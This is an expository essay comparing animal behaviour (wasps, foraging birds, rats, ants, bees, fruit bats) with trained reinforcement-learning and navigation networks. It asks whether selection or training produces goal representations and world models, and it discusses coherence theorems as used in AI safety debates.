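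Suppose a fig has room for 160 eggs, and every mother lays 16 sons before any daughters. A single mother fills the fig and has 10% sons. Two mothers lay 80 eggs each and have 20% sons, and four lay 40 each and have 40%. These figures are close to both Hamilton's formula and typical observations, even though every mother follows the same fixed sequence. With eight mothers, the proportion would be 80%, whereas Hamilton's formula never goes above 50%. Greeff and Kjellberg report that real wasps also produce mostly sons when there are unnaturally many mothers in a fig.

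In 13 of the species that Greeff and Kjellberg reviewed, mothers each lay more sons when other mothers are present, which the fixed sequence can't explain. Researchers tested two of these species by putting a mother in a fig with females they had sterilized, either by cutting off their egg-laying organs or by irradiating them. The mother still laid more sons, so she was probably responding to the presence of other females. In one experiment, mothers responded to a second female that arrived within half an hour, but not to one that arrived after four hours.

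*Ceratosolen galili* wasps also adjust their sex ratio when the other female is from a different species, *C. arabicus*, whose sons don't compete with theirs for mates. This looks like a rule responding to the wrong cue, but it isn't conclusive, because an animal that planned would make the same mistake if it couldn't tell the species apart. Still, a fixed sequence and a response to other females explain most of what the wasps do, and neither requires a representation of mate competition.

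Patch leaving may be just as simple. A bird could leave a bush whenever it has gone a certain time without finding a berry. Since the gaps between berries grow as the bush empties, the bird would leave at roughly the right moment. A more flexible rule is to keep a running average of recent intake and leave when current intake drops below it. This is close to the optimal rule in the marginal value theorem, and it would work at many distances between bushes. But the bird needs only its average and current intake, and neither would help it predict the results of acting differently.

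Eliassen (2009) notes that models of patch use often don't explain how a forager can arrive at the optimal behaviour. Pierce and Ollason raise this as an objection, citing work which implies that animals learning in certain ways would need infinite time to reach the optimum exactly. But an animal that stays in a patch 50% too long can do as little as 4% worse than the optimum, so it doesn't need to reach it exactly.

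Some of the experiments in Nonacs's review suggest that birds use rules like these. In a laboratory where travel times varied at random, starlings stayed longer in a patch after a long journey than after a short one. Pigeons also responded to their most recent journey. Under the theorem, only the average travel time should matter, because the last journey doesn't affect how long the next will take. A rule that gives extra weight to recent experience would produce this mistake. Such a rule may even be better in the wild, where a long journey can be a sign that food has become scarce.

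So the models' successes with wasps and birds don't show that these animals represent the problems they are solving. The theorems on capable agents don't imply a world model here either, because keeping up food intake in one kind of environment is a very narrow task.

### Patch leaving in trained networks

Researchers can give artificial agents the same problem and then examine their internal workings. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 neural networks to forage in a simulated world with two patches. An agent's reward fell by about 1% with each step it spent in a patch, and the patch darkened to show this. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value. The training was model-free, meaning the agents learned by trial and error which actions led to reward, without any component designed to predict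 what would happen next.

The agents learned to leave patches before exhausting them, and stayed about ten steps longer for each extra metre between patches. They stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. However, their training discounted future rewards, so that a reward now counted for more than the same reward later. Discounting makes it worth staying longer, because leaving means giving up immediate rewards for better ones after the journey. When Wispinski and colleagues included discounting in the calculation, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps, which was not statistically significant. They changed the model after it failed to fit, as Cowie did, but their change was much safer because they had set the discount rates themselves.

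Wispinski and colleagues examined activity inside one trained agent. Some of its units became more active during a stay in a patch, and their activity rose faster on visits that ended early. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys show a similar pattern. This pattern resembles evidence accumulation, in which a signal builds until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. When the patches were farther apart, the activity had to rise further before the agent left. In monkeys, the activity also rises more slowly. Wispinski and colleagues found similar results in several other agents, but caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily use evidence accumulation.

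This is some evidence that training and natural selection converge on similar behaviour, and perhaps on similar mechanisms. But the shared mechanism seems to be a signal that rises to a threshold, which is closer to a rule of thumb than to a plan. The study didn't search for a world model, so it can't rule one out.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that prediction matters more than this suggests. They compared two model-free methods, PPO and R2D2, with DreamerV2, which learns a world model and trains its behaviour on imagined experience. DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's predictions at all four distances between patches, though it tended to stay slightly too long. PPO stayed much too long and wandered between patches, while R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task. Fonseca and colleagues conclude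 that efficient patch leaving comes from the ability to anticipate, not from reward maximization alone.

The comparison doesn't show that a forager needs a world model. Fonseca and colleagues trained each method only three times and didn't tune any of them, so PPO and R2D2 might have done better with other settings. They also trained for 1.5 million steps, whereas Wispinski and colleagues trained their successful model-free agents for 120 million. A world model may only help an agent learn from less experience. That would still be a reason for selection to favour world models in animals, which have short lives and can't survive many mistakes. But DreamerV2's designers built in its world model, so we can't infer from its success whether training would produce one in a network that started without it.

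In both studies, the distance between patches stayed the same throughout each episode. A better test for a world model would be to add a wall that doubles the journey partway through an episode, using agents that have never encountered a wall. An agent that predicts the consequences of leaving should stay longer as soon as it sees the wall, while one that relies on a running average would start to stay longer only after making the longer journey.

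## Inconsistent choices and the goals of animals

Optimality models predict an animal's choices from an assumed goal, whereas coherence theorems derive a goal from choices. On the usual reading, these theorems show that an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it were pursuing a single goal, and some AI safety researchers use them to argue that advanced AI will be goal-directed. The argument should apply to animals too, because natural selection penalizes wasteful choices. But biologists have found inconsistent choices in birds, bees and even slime moulds.

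### What coherence theorems say

Suppose a fox prefers den A to den B, B to C, and C to A. Circular preferences like these are intransitive. If the fox moves whenever it can get a den it prefers, it will walk from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B. It ends up where it started, with less energy. The fox has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have been better in some respect the fox cares about and worse in none. Philosophers call this a money pump because a trader could exploit a person with such preferences by charging a small fee for every swap.

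The usual claim is that an observer can describe any agent that avoids dominated strategies as maximizing expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The observer infers utilities from the agent's choices. For example, suppose a bird's utility is 1 for a beetle and 0 for nothing. If the bird is indifferent between a guaranteed berry and a 60% chance of a beetle, the berry has a utility of 0.6. The bird should then prefer the berry to a 50% chance of a beetle.

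The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that such numbers exist if and only if the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences don't go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers one option to another, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third outcome.
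- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that every possible agent can be described as maximizing some utility function. An observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever action the agent actually takes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches then maximizes its utility perfectly. So does the fox, if its utility function rewards walking in circles. We can call the fox wasteful only if we assume that it cares about dens and energy rather than the walk itself. So the theorems can't show that an agent steers towards outcomes unless we add an assumption about what it cares about.

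Selection could supply part of that assumption. A fox that exhausts itself will probably leave fewer cubs, whatever it cares about. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the theorems imply some pressure towards consistently making favoured outcomes more likely. That seems right, but natural selection can only act against inconsistent choices to the extent that they reduce an animal's reproductive success.

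In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

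A preferential gap can lose you money if you swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Thornley shows that, if you know in advance which swaps are coming, this policy never makes you act against your preferences. So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without a utility function. A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title relies on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem", and that any theorem linking some way of avoiding self-defeating choices to some kind of consistency should count. That is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't show that capable agents must maximize expected utility.

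Wentworth counts coherence theorems among the existing selection theorems, but he thinks their assumptions are too strong for real agents, especially humans. One problem is that the theorems allow utilities only over outcomes the agent can bet on, whereas people care about things that no bet could settle. He also argues that a set of utilities describes the goal of an agent with internal state better than a single utility does, as if the agent contained several subagents. For example, one part of an animal might value food and another safety, and the animal might accept a change only if it leaves neither part worse off. Wentworth says he was surprised by how well this matches human values.

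### Experiments on jays, bees, hummingbirds and slime moulds

Tom Waite tested transitivity in 12 wild gray jays in Ontario. Each bird chose between two wire-mesh tubes and hopped into one to collect raisins. A tube held one raisin 28 centimetres inside, two raisins at 42 centimetres, or three at 56 centimetres. Going deeper presumably felt more dangerous. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options.

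On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time, and two over three 82% of the time. If each option had a fixed value, they should have preferred one raisin to three even more strongly, but they chose the single raisin only 48% of the time. The birds as a group had no clear preference between one raisin and three, so this is not quite a cycle, but fixed values can't easily explain it. A rule of thumb could explain it, such as taking the nearer food unless the farther tube holds a lot more. One extra raisin then wouldn't be worth the risk, but two might be.

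In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir let 15 honeybees choose between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three bees had cyclical preferences, preferring flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. The other 12 made choices consistent with giving each flower a fixed value. Their choices were also consistent with the explanation Shafir favoured, in which a bee compares two flowers on depth and volume separately and never gives either an overall value.

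Another way to test for fixed values is to add an inferior option, called a decoy. In people, a decoy tends to draw choices towards whichever option is better than it in every way. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) reports a test for this effect in 16 wild rufous hummingbirds. The birds fed from artificial flowers, which were small wells of sugar water with coloured rings to show what each contained. The table gives each option's share of a bird's last 100 choices, averaged across birds.

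| Flower | Volume | Sugar | Energy gain | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 15 µl | 40% | 81.9 J/s | 41% | 28% |
| Large | 45 µl | 30% | 92.0 J/s | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 59.5 J/s | – | 17% |

If each flower had a fixed value, the decoy should have taken choices from the other two in proportion to their popularity, leaving about 34% for the sweet flower and 49% for the large one. Instead, most of its share came from the sweet flower. Bateson and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because the decoy was worse than the sweet flower in both respects. They suggest that the birds mainly noticed volume, which varied much more than sweetness, and that the decoy competed with the sweet flower because their volumes were similar. But their suggestion doesn't explain why seven birds chose one of the original flowers more often after the decoy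 appeared.

The hummingbirds' inconsistency was probably harmless. On average they ranked the three flowers by the energy each provided, and the decoy shifted their preference towards the richer of the two original flowers. There would be no selection pressure against an inconsistency like that.

The simplest organism to show a decoy effect is *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled slime mould with no brain. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it a food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal under bright light, which harms the slime mould. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, it moved towards each equally often. When the researchers added a food with only 1% oatmeal in the dark, about 80% of the slime moulds went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food.

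*Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) explains how a slime mould, which is a single cell, can choose. Every part of the cell rhythmically contracts and expands, faster near food and more slowly near light. Each part influences the rhythm of its neighbours, and the fluid inside flows towards the more attractive place. An observer could say that the slime mould wants food and dislikes light, but Reid's explanation doesn't require it to store a description of either outcome.

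Decoys don't affect every animal. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of house-hunting ants resist them in some situations. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, found that starlings' preferences shifted with the options on offer but never broke transitivity. Hemingway (2021) cites decoy effects in frogs and fish, and adds that biologists still don't understand their causes well. If the reports are representative, birds, insects and slime moulds have all come to value options by comparing them with the alternatives. They would then have converged on comparing nearby foods, which takes less computation than giving each an absolute value, rather than on a utility function.

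### Adaptive explanations

A person may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight afterwards, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences are not inconsistent, because the person's appetite has changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use this example to criticize decoy experiments on animals. Researchers can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by eating, so a generous decoy leaves it less hungry than a poor one.

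Researchers tested starlings that had to choose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. The first experiment used no decoy. Instead, the researchers gave the birds extra food to imitate the effect of a generous or a poor decoy, and birds that had eaten less preferred the large meal more strongly. In the second experiment, six birds trained with real decoys tended to shift in the same way, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. For six other birds, the researchers made up the difference in food between the decoys, and the shift disappeared. With so few birds, the experiment could have missed a weak effect of the decoy itself, but hunger alone can produce what looks like a decoy effect.

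Hunger might also have affected the hummingbirds, since a visit to the decoy gave them less energy than a visit to either of the other flowers. Hunger is a less likely explanation for the slime mould, which doesn't need days of training because it touches all the foods on offer before it moves towards one.

John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and their colleagues offer a different defence. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), they show that an animal gaining food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity and respond to inferior options, because the food available now can indicate what will be available soon.

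Suppose a bird sees a beetle and a fly, and can catch only one before the other escapes. The beetle provides 10 units of energy and takes five minutes to eat, while the fly provides 3 units and takes one minute. If other food yields 1 unit a minute, the bird will gain 10 units in five minutes by starting with the beetle and only 7 by starting with the fly. If there is also a cluster of aphids that yields 2 units a minute, starting with the fly and moving on to the aphids gives 11 units, while the beetle or the aphids alone would give 10. So the presence of the aphids should make the bird switch from the beetle to the fly, even though it doesn't choose the aphids first.

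An animal can expect a different future depending on which pair of options it is offered, so its best choices can even form a cycle. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) gives the example of someone who takes apples over oranges and cherries over apples, but oranges over cherries. Waite adapted Houston's earlier model to the gray jays and found conditions under which it predicts their pattern of choices, though he didn't claim that the choices were adaptive where the birds lived.

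These defences all describe the options in more detail. Food when hungry becomes a different outcome from food when full, and a beetle with aphids nearby becomes a different option from a beetle alone. Shah's argument also relied on this, and with enough detail any behaviour can be made consistent. The extra detail is informative only when it predicts something new. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' explanation did this by predicting that feeding the birds would remove the effect.

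Other choices by starlings are harder to defend as the best response to their present situation. Birds that had learned about two identical food sources, one while hungry and the other while better fed, later preferred the first, whether or not they were hungry when choosing. Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, found that this preference persisted even when the first source was somewhat slower. When it took 17.5 seconds to deliver food and the other took 10, the birds were indifferent, although they still knew the delays. They seem to have remembered how much each source had benefited them, without adjusting for how hungry they had been. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer, in *State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate*, report the same kind of valuation in an insect, so it may have evolved more than once.

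### Drives and evolutionary traps

Even an animal with perfectly consistent choices might not have the goal that selection favours. Probably no animal except humans has any idea of reproductive success. Animals have drives to eat, mate and escape, which are triggered by cues such as sweetness or a moving shadow. These drives promoted reproduction in the environments where they evolved. An evolutionary trap is a change in the environment after which responding to a cue no longer brings that benefit.

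In the early 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz watched male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base, much like the wing cases of a very large female. For most of the species' history, a male that approached anything like this would nearly always have found a female.

Sea turtles hatch at night and head for the brightest part of the low horizon. On a natural beach, this is usually the sea, which reflects the sky, while dunes and plants make the land side darker. Near a town, street lamps can be brighter than the sea, so hatchlings crawl inland, where many die of exhaustion or dehydration or are hit by cars.

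The beetles are better evidence than the turtles that an animal lacks a flexible goal. A hatchling has never seen the sea, so even one that wanted to reach it and planned a route might mistake a lamp for it. The beetle can touch the bottle and its attempts to mate always fail, yet it keeps trying despite this feedback. An animal could still represent "reach the bright place" as a goal, so neither case rules out goal representations. But both show that selecting for reproduction doesn't necessarily produce an animal that aims to reproduce. Even knowing what reproduction is doesn't guarantee that aim, since many people use contraception.

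### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists use outcome devaluation experiments to tell whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. They teach the animal to work for a food, make the food unappealing in a separate setting, and then see whether the animal still works for it.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in 1981. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a second kind arrived regardless of what they did. With the lever out of reach, the researchers made some rats ill by injection after they ate the first kind, and others after they ate the second. When the rats could use the lever again, it produced no food, so they couldn't learn anything new from pressing it. The rats that now disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others.

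Pressing the lever had never made a rat ill, so a habit of pressing, built up by reward, should have stayed as strong as before. To press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that the lever produced those pellets with its new dislike of them. Its knowledge of the lever stayed the same while the value of the outcome changed, as expected of a goal representation. In a related experiment that tests rats' knowledge of the lever, food starts to arrive just as often without a press, and rats press less even though they still want the food.

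Rats also form habits. Adams found in 1982 that rats adjusted their behaviour when the pellets were devalued after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that, after long training, rats with only one action formed a habit, while rats with two actions that earned different foods still responded to devaluation. This resembles the prediction from the theorems on capable agents that narrow tasks need only rules of thumb, although the difference between the rats arose through learning within a lifetime, not selection over generations.

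The two kinds of control depend on different parts of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. In experiments by Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine, rats with damage to the inner part became insensitive to devaluation, while rats with damage to the outer part stayed sensitive even after training that would normally produce a habit. This is evidence about structure as well as behaviour, and it comes closer to meeting Wentworth's demand for distinct parts than any pattern of consistent choices could.

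The rats' goals have limits, however. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry kept pressing for food when they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. A rat apparently has to learn from experience how much a food is worth to it in a given state. Similarly, the starlings valued a food by what it had done for them when they were hungry. The task also requires a rat to predict only what a single press will produce. Monkeys and people also respond to devaluation, but they may have inherited the ability from the same early mammals as rats did, in which case all three count as one origin.

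### Attributed goals and held goals

Biologists often say that an animal is trying to maximize its food intake or its number of descendants. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines this way of talking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Sometimes biologists treat the organism as the agent and its traits as means to an end, and sometimes they treat natural selection itself as the agent, as if it were choosing among variants. *Irrational choice and the value of information* takes the second approach, attributing the optimization to natural selection rather than to the animal. It explains why starlings can prefer a source that gives less food but signals early whether food is coming. The signal is useless in the experiment, but a bird in the wild could use one like it to decide when to give up and search elsewhere.

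Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits work together towards a single goal. Most organisms roughly meet this condition, because their genes usually all depend on the same body reproducing. Some genes break this unity, for example by destroying sperm that carry a rival version. An organism can have unity of purpose without representing that purpose. A gray jay's appetite and its caution can both serve reproduction even if nothing in its brain puts food and danger on a common scale.

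A biologist may attribute a goal to an animal to explain why selection kept a trait, but the animal's own goal, if it has one, explains what it will do when circumstances change. Adams and Dickinson's rats could be described throughout as pursuing survival and reproduction, but the goal they held was a particular kind of pellet, until the pellets made them ill. The same distinction applies to a trained network. Its low error shows what training rewarded, but not whether the network represents a goal. To find that out, researchers would have to change the value of an outcome and see whether the network's behaviour changes without further training.

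## Maps in animals and in trained navigation networks

Researchers use devaluation experiments to look for a goal representation. Navigation offers the best tests for a world model, because researchers can carry an animal somewhere unexpected, or send it to a new place, and infer what it knows from its route. They can also give trained networks much the same task and examine the networks' memories directly.

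### Path integration in desert ants

*Cataglyphis* ants search for food on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* describes trips of up to 1,200 metres, after which an ant returns straight to its nest along a route it has never walked.

The ants do this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of their own movements. If an ant walks a distance *d*₁ in direction θ₁, then *d*₂ in direction θ₂ and so on, its position relative to the nest is

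(*x*, *y*) = (Σ *d*ᵢ cos θᵢ, Σ *d*ᵢ sin θᵢ)

and its way home, called the home vector, is (−*x*, −*y*). An ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from home, roughly to the southwest. It doesn't need to remember the path, because it only has to add each new step to the total. Two numbers are enough, however much the ant wanders.

Displacement experiments reveal the home vector. Researchers catch an ant at a feeder, carry it to another part of the salt pan and let it go. The ant runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searches in loops around the spot where the nest would have been if it had not been moved.

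The ant gets its directions from the sun's position and the pattern of polarized light in the sky, but biologists took longer to work out how it measures distance. *Walking on inclines* explains that energy use can't be the measure, because ants carrying heavy food home still judge the distance correctly. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested whether ants count their steps. They let ants walk to a feeder, then glued stilts to their legs or cut their legs short. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 50% too far, while those on stumps stopped a little over halfway. Ants that made both journeys on altered legs judged the distance correctly, so the alterations hadn't simply made them clumsy.

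Ants also judge distance by how the ground seems to move beneath them. *Two distance memories in desert ants* notes that the two mechanisms appear to have evolved independently.

The home vector is a world model only in a minimal sense. It is enough to predict how a step will change the distance to the nest, but it contains nothing about obstacles or other places. As the theorems on capable agents would suggest, the ant needs some memory, because the right direction depends on a journey it can no longer observe. But it needs very little, because it has only one destination and the ground is open.

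### Shortcuts and cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948, and biologists have argued about it since. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most biologists agree that an animal with a cognitive map represents several places in a single coordinate system, so it can work out a path between any two of them. The usual test is whether an animal can take a new shortcut between places it knows.

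Many animals get around well without this ability. *Animal navigation without mental representation* describes two simpler methods besides path integration. An animal can head straight for something it can see, such as a tall tree, or it can follow a route by remembering what to do at each landmark, such as turning left at the oak. Neither method would let it work out how to get from the middle of one route to the middle of another.

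Even a new shortcut isn't proof of a map. Suppose an ant remembers seeds 30 metres east of its nest and a dead beetle 40 metres north. To get from the beetle to the seeds, it can subtract one vector from the other and head 30 metres east and 40 metres south. This path between two known places is new, but the ant needs only its own position and two stored vectors to find it. If someone carries the ant elsewhere in a closed box, its running total of its own movements will be wrong and the method will fail. Displacement is therefore a stricter test, because the animal has to recognize where it is from its surroundings.

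When researchers displace birds on their first migration, the birds keep flying in the same compass direction and miss their destination. Experienced birds that are displaced change course and head for their usual destination. The young birds seem to inherit a direction, which works well as a rule of thumb unless they are displaced. The experienced birds must have learned something about where places are.

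### The dispute over honeybees

Honeybees matter to the argument from convergence because they are the best-studied candidates for a cognitive map outside the vertebrates. Mammals and birds both inherited a hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, from their common ancestor, so their maps may not have evolved independently. A map in an insect would be much better evidence of a separate origin.

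*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes an experiment in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues trained bees to a feeder several hundred metres from the hive. They caught each bee as it was about to leave the feeder, carried it in a dark box to a new release site, and followed its flight by radar. The bee first flew as if it were still at the feeder, just as a displaced ant would. After searching for a while, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. It couldn't see either place when it set off.

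A bee might do this without a map if it had learned a home direction for each part of the landscape, such as "from the pond, fly north". In 2014, James Cheeseman and colleagues tried to rule this out by disrupting the bees' sense of time. Bees use the sun as a compass, so they need to know the time to allow for its movement across the sky. At noon, when the sun is in the south, a bee whose internal clock is still at nine in the morning will treat the sun as if it were in the southeast. If it tries to fly north, it will fly northeast.

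Cheeseman and colleagues anaesthetized bees for six hours, which slows or stops the bees' internal clock. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, which argues for a map, reports that the first part of these bees' flight shifted to the east, as expected, but that they then got home as successfully as other bees. If they had relied on directions learned relative to the sun, they should have gone wrong near the pond too. The area was also flat, with nothing on the skyline rising more than two degrees, so the bees had few distant landmarks. The researchers concluded that the bees knew how features on the ground were arranged around the hive.

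Allen Cheung and colleagues replied in the same year with *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*. They objected that Cheeseman and colleagues had assumed a bee could use features on the ground to tell where it was, but not to get home without a map. A bee that recognizes a row of bushes may also remember which way to fly along them. This objection seems right, because the experiment shows that bees can find their way without an accurate sun compass, and they could do that by following a remembered view or a line on the ground.

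Later experiments used places the bees had never fed at. A returning forager performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees the direction and distance of food from the hive. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that bees can take shortcuts between a feeder they know and a place they have learned about from a dance. They could do this without a map, by subtracting one vector from the other. In 2023, Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues caught bees that had just followed a dance and released them at distant sites. Each bee first flew roughly in the direction the dance had indicated, which was wrong from the release site, but its later searching was biased towards the true location of the food. A remembered route to the food can't explain this bias. The bee has to recognize where it is and combine that with a vector that starts at the hive. The evidence for some kind of map in bees is therefore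 stronger than it was in 2014, although biased searching is less convincing than a straight flight to the food would be.

### Fruit bats tracked in the wild

In the wild, it is hard to know whether an animal's shortcut is new, because the animal may have taken that route before anyone was watching. In 2020, Lee Harten, Yossi Yovel and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking young Egyptian fruit bats from their first flight outdoors. With a record of everywhere each bat had been, they found that the bats took direct routes they had never flown before.

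In the same year, Sivan Toledo, Ran Nathan and colleagues published tracks of 172 fruit bats in the Hula Valley in Israel. The bats mostly made long, straight flights to particular trees, often by shortcuts, and rarely searched at random. Simulations of simpler strategies didn't reproduce their movements. *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre* reports 13,477 mapped fruit trees in the valley, plus about 18,000 in orchards. Each bat uses a small subset of these and returns to the same trees for weeks.

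The bats may depend on distant landmarks. In 2011, Asaf Tsoar and colleagues released some bats at the bottom of a deep crater, where they became disoriented, and others on its edge, where they flew home. But to use a distant landmark to get from one fig tree to another, a bat also has to know where both trees are in relation to it, which comes close to the definition of a map.

A map is useful when an animal has to find new routes between places it knows. A bat that visits 20 trees could fly between 190 pairs of them. It could learn 190 routes, or it could remember the trees' positions, which takes 40 numbers, and work out any route when it needs one. If it only ever flew from its cave to one tree and back, a map would offer no advantage.

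How an animal navigates depends on the obstacles it faces as well as its ability to learn. *Wild cognition* contrasts fruit bats and elephants, which take unique routes through areas they know, with baboons and capuchin monkeys, which mostly use a network of established routes. This difference doesn't imply that monkeys are less intelligent than bats. A bat can fly straight over most obstacles, so it can reach a tree just by knowing its direction. A baboon may have to walk around a cliff, so it may do better on a path it knows is clear.

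### Place cells and grid cells

In mammals, researchers can also look for the map inside the brain. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is at one or a few locations. Each grid cell in the nearby entorhinal cortex fires at many locations, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and spacing differs between modules. Within a module, the cells' firing patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so that together they cover the whole floor.

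This code is easiest to understand along a corridor. Suppose one module has three cells, which fire in turn and repeat every three metres. A second has four cells that repeat every four metres, and a third has five that repeat every five. No single cell is enough to identify the animal's position, but the combination of active cells doesn't recur for 60 metres. These 12 cells can therefore distinguish 60 positions a metre apart, whereas place cells with one location each would need 60 cells. The code is also easy to update, because each module switches to its next cell whenever the animal moves forward a metre, wherever it is.

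This makes grid cells well suited to path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that the brain uses them this way. The most specific evidence comes from mice in which researchers removed a type of receptor from this part of the brain. This disrupted the grid cells but not other cells that respond to location, and the mice became worse at path integration.

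Researchers have found grid cells in mice, rats and bats, and similar activity in monkeys and humans. A grid cell's firing locations seem to form a lattice only when the animal moves over a surface. In three dimensions they appear scattered, although most theories predict a lattice there too. The animals studied are all mammals and probably inherited grid cells from a common ancestor, so the findings may count as only one origin. Trained networks therefore seemed to offer a chance to see whether the same cells would arise a second time.

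### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, asked whether a network would build a map if nothing in its design encouraged it to. They placed simulated agents in virtual copies of real houses and gave them instructions equivalent to "go 5 metres north and 2 metres west". The agents couldn't see or feel anything. They sensed only their position and heading relative to where they had started, so they didn't need to do path integration. Each agent was an ordinary recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Training rewarded it for getting closer to the target and for reaching it.

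In houses they had never been in, the blind agents reached the target 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Their routes were longer, with an efficiency of 62.9% compared with 83.0%, where 100% would mean always succeeding by the shortest path. They mostly felt their way along walls, but they were more efficient than a simple algorithm that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits. That algorithm's efficiency was only 46%, even when it was told the better way to turn.

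Agents without memory almost always failed. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agents travelled 89 metres on average. So they were using information from far back in the journey, but this alone doesn't show that the information amounted to a map.

Wijmans and colleagues adapted a 1970s experiment in which Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around a field and let it watch someone hide food. When released, the chimpanzee collected the food by a shorter route than the one it had been shown. Wijmans and colleagues let one blind agent reach its target, then copied its memory into a second blind agent at the original starting point. The second agent took a more efficient route than the first, scoring 85.0% for efficiency. Some of this improvement did not come from the memory, since a second agent with a blank memory scored only 13 points lower, and that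 13-point difference is the better measure of what the memory contributed.

The transplanted memory worked equally well for the return from the target to the start. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited, for example by walking diagonally across a room instead of around its sides. These deviations were small. When the first agent had taken a poor route, the second's average distance from that route was 0.32 metres on the way to the target and 0.55 metres on the way back.

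Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. They measured each plan's overlap with the real one by dividing the area that is open floor in both plans by the area that is open floor in either. The overlap averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same path. The maps are crude, and part of their accuracy comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. For example, if an agent had walked along one wall, the network tended to draw another wall parallel to it.

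The transplants are stronger evidence than the floor plans because they show that an agent can act on the information. However, the second agents were trained to use transplanted memories, and the first agents may not have used their own memories in the same way. A more convincing test would be to block an agent's route partway through a journey and see whether it chose the best alternative through places it already knew.

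The map also depended on training conditions. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest routes, succeeding every time in that house and never in a new one. This fits the prediction that selection on narrow tasks requires less of a world model, although they didn't check whether the single-house agents had maps too. The results for agents with a depth camera were unclear. Floor plans from their trained memories were slightly worse than plans from untrained ones by the overlap measure (40.1% and 42.9%), but better by another measure of accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent builds a map only when it has no easier solution. A depth camera may provide one, since an agent that can see a doorway may not need to remember where it is.

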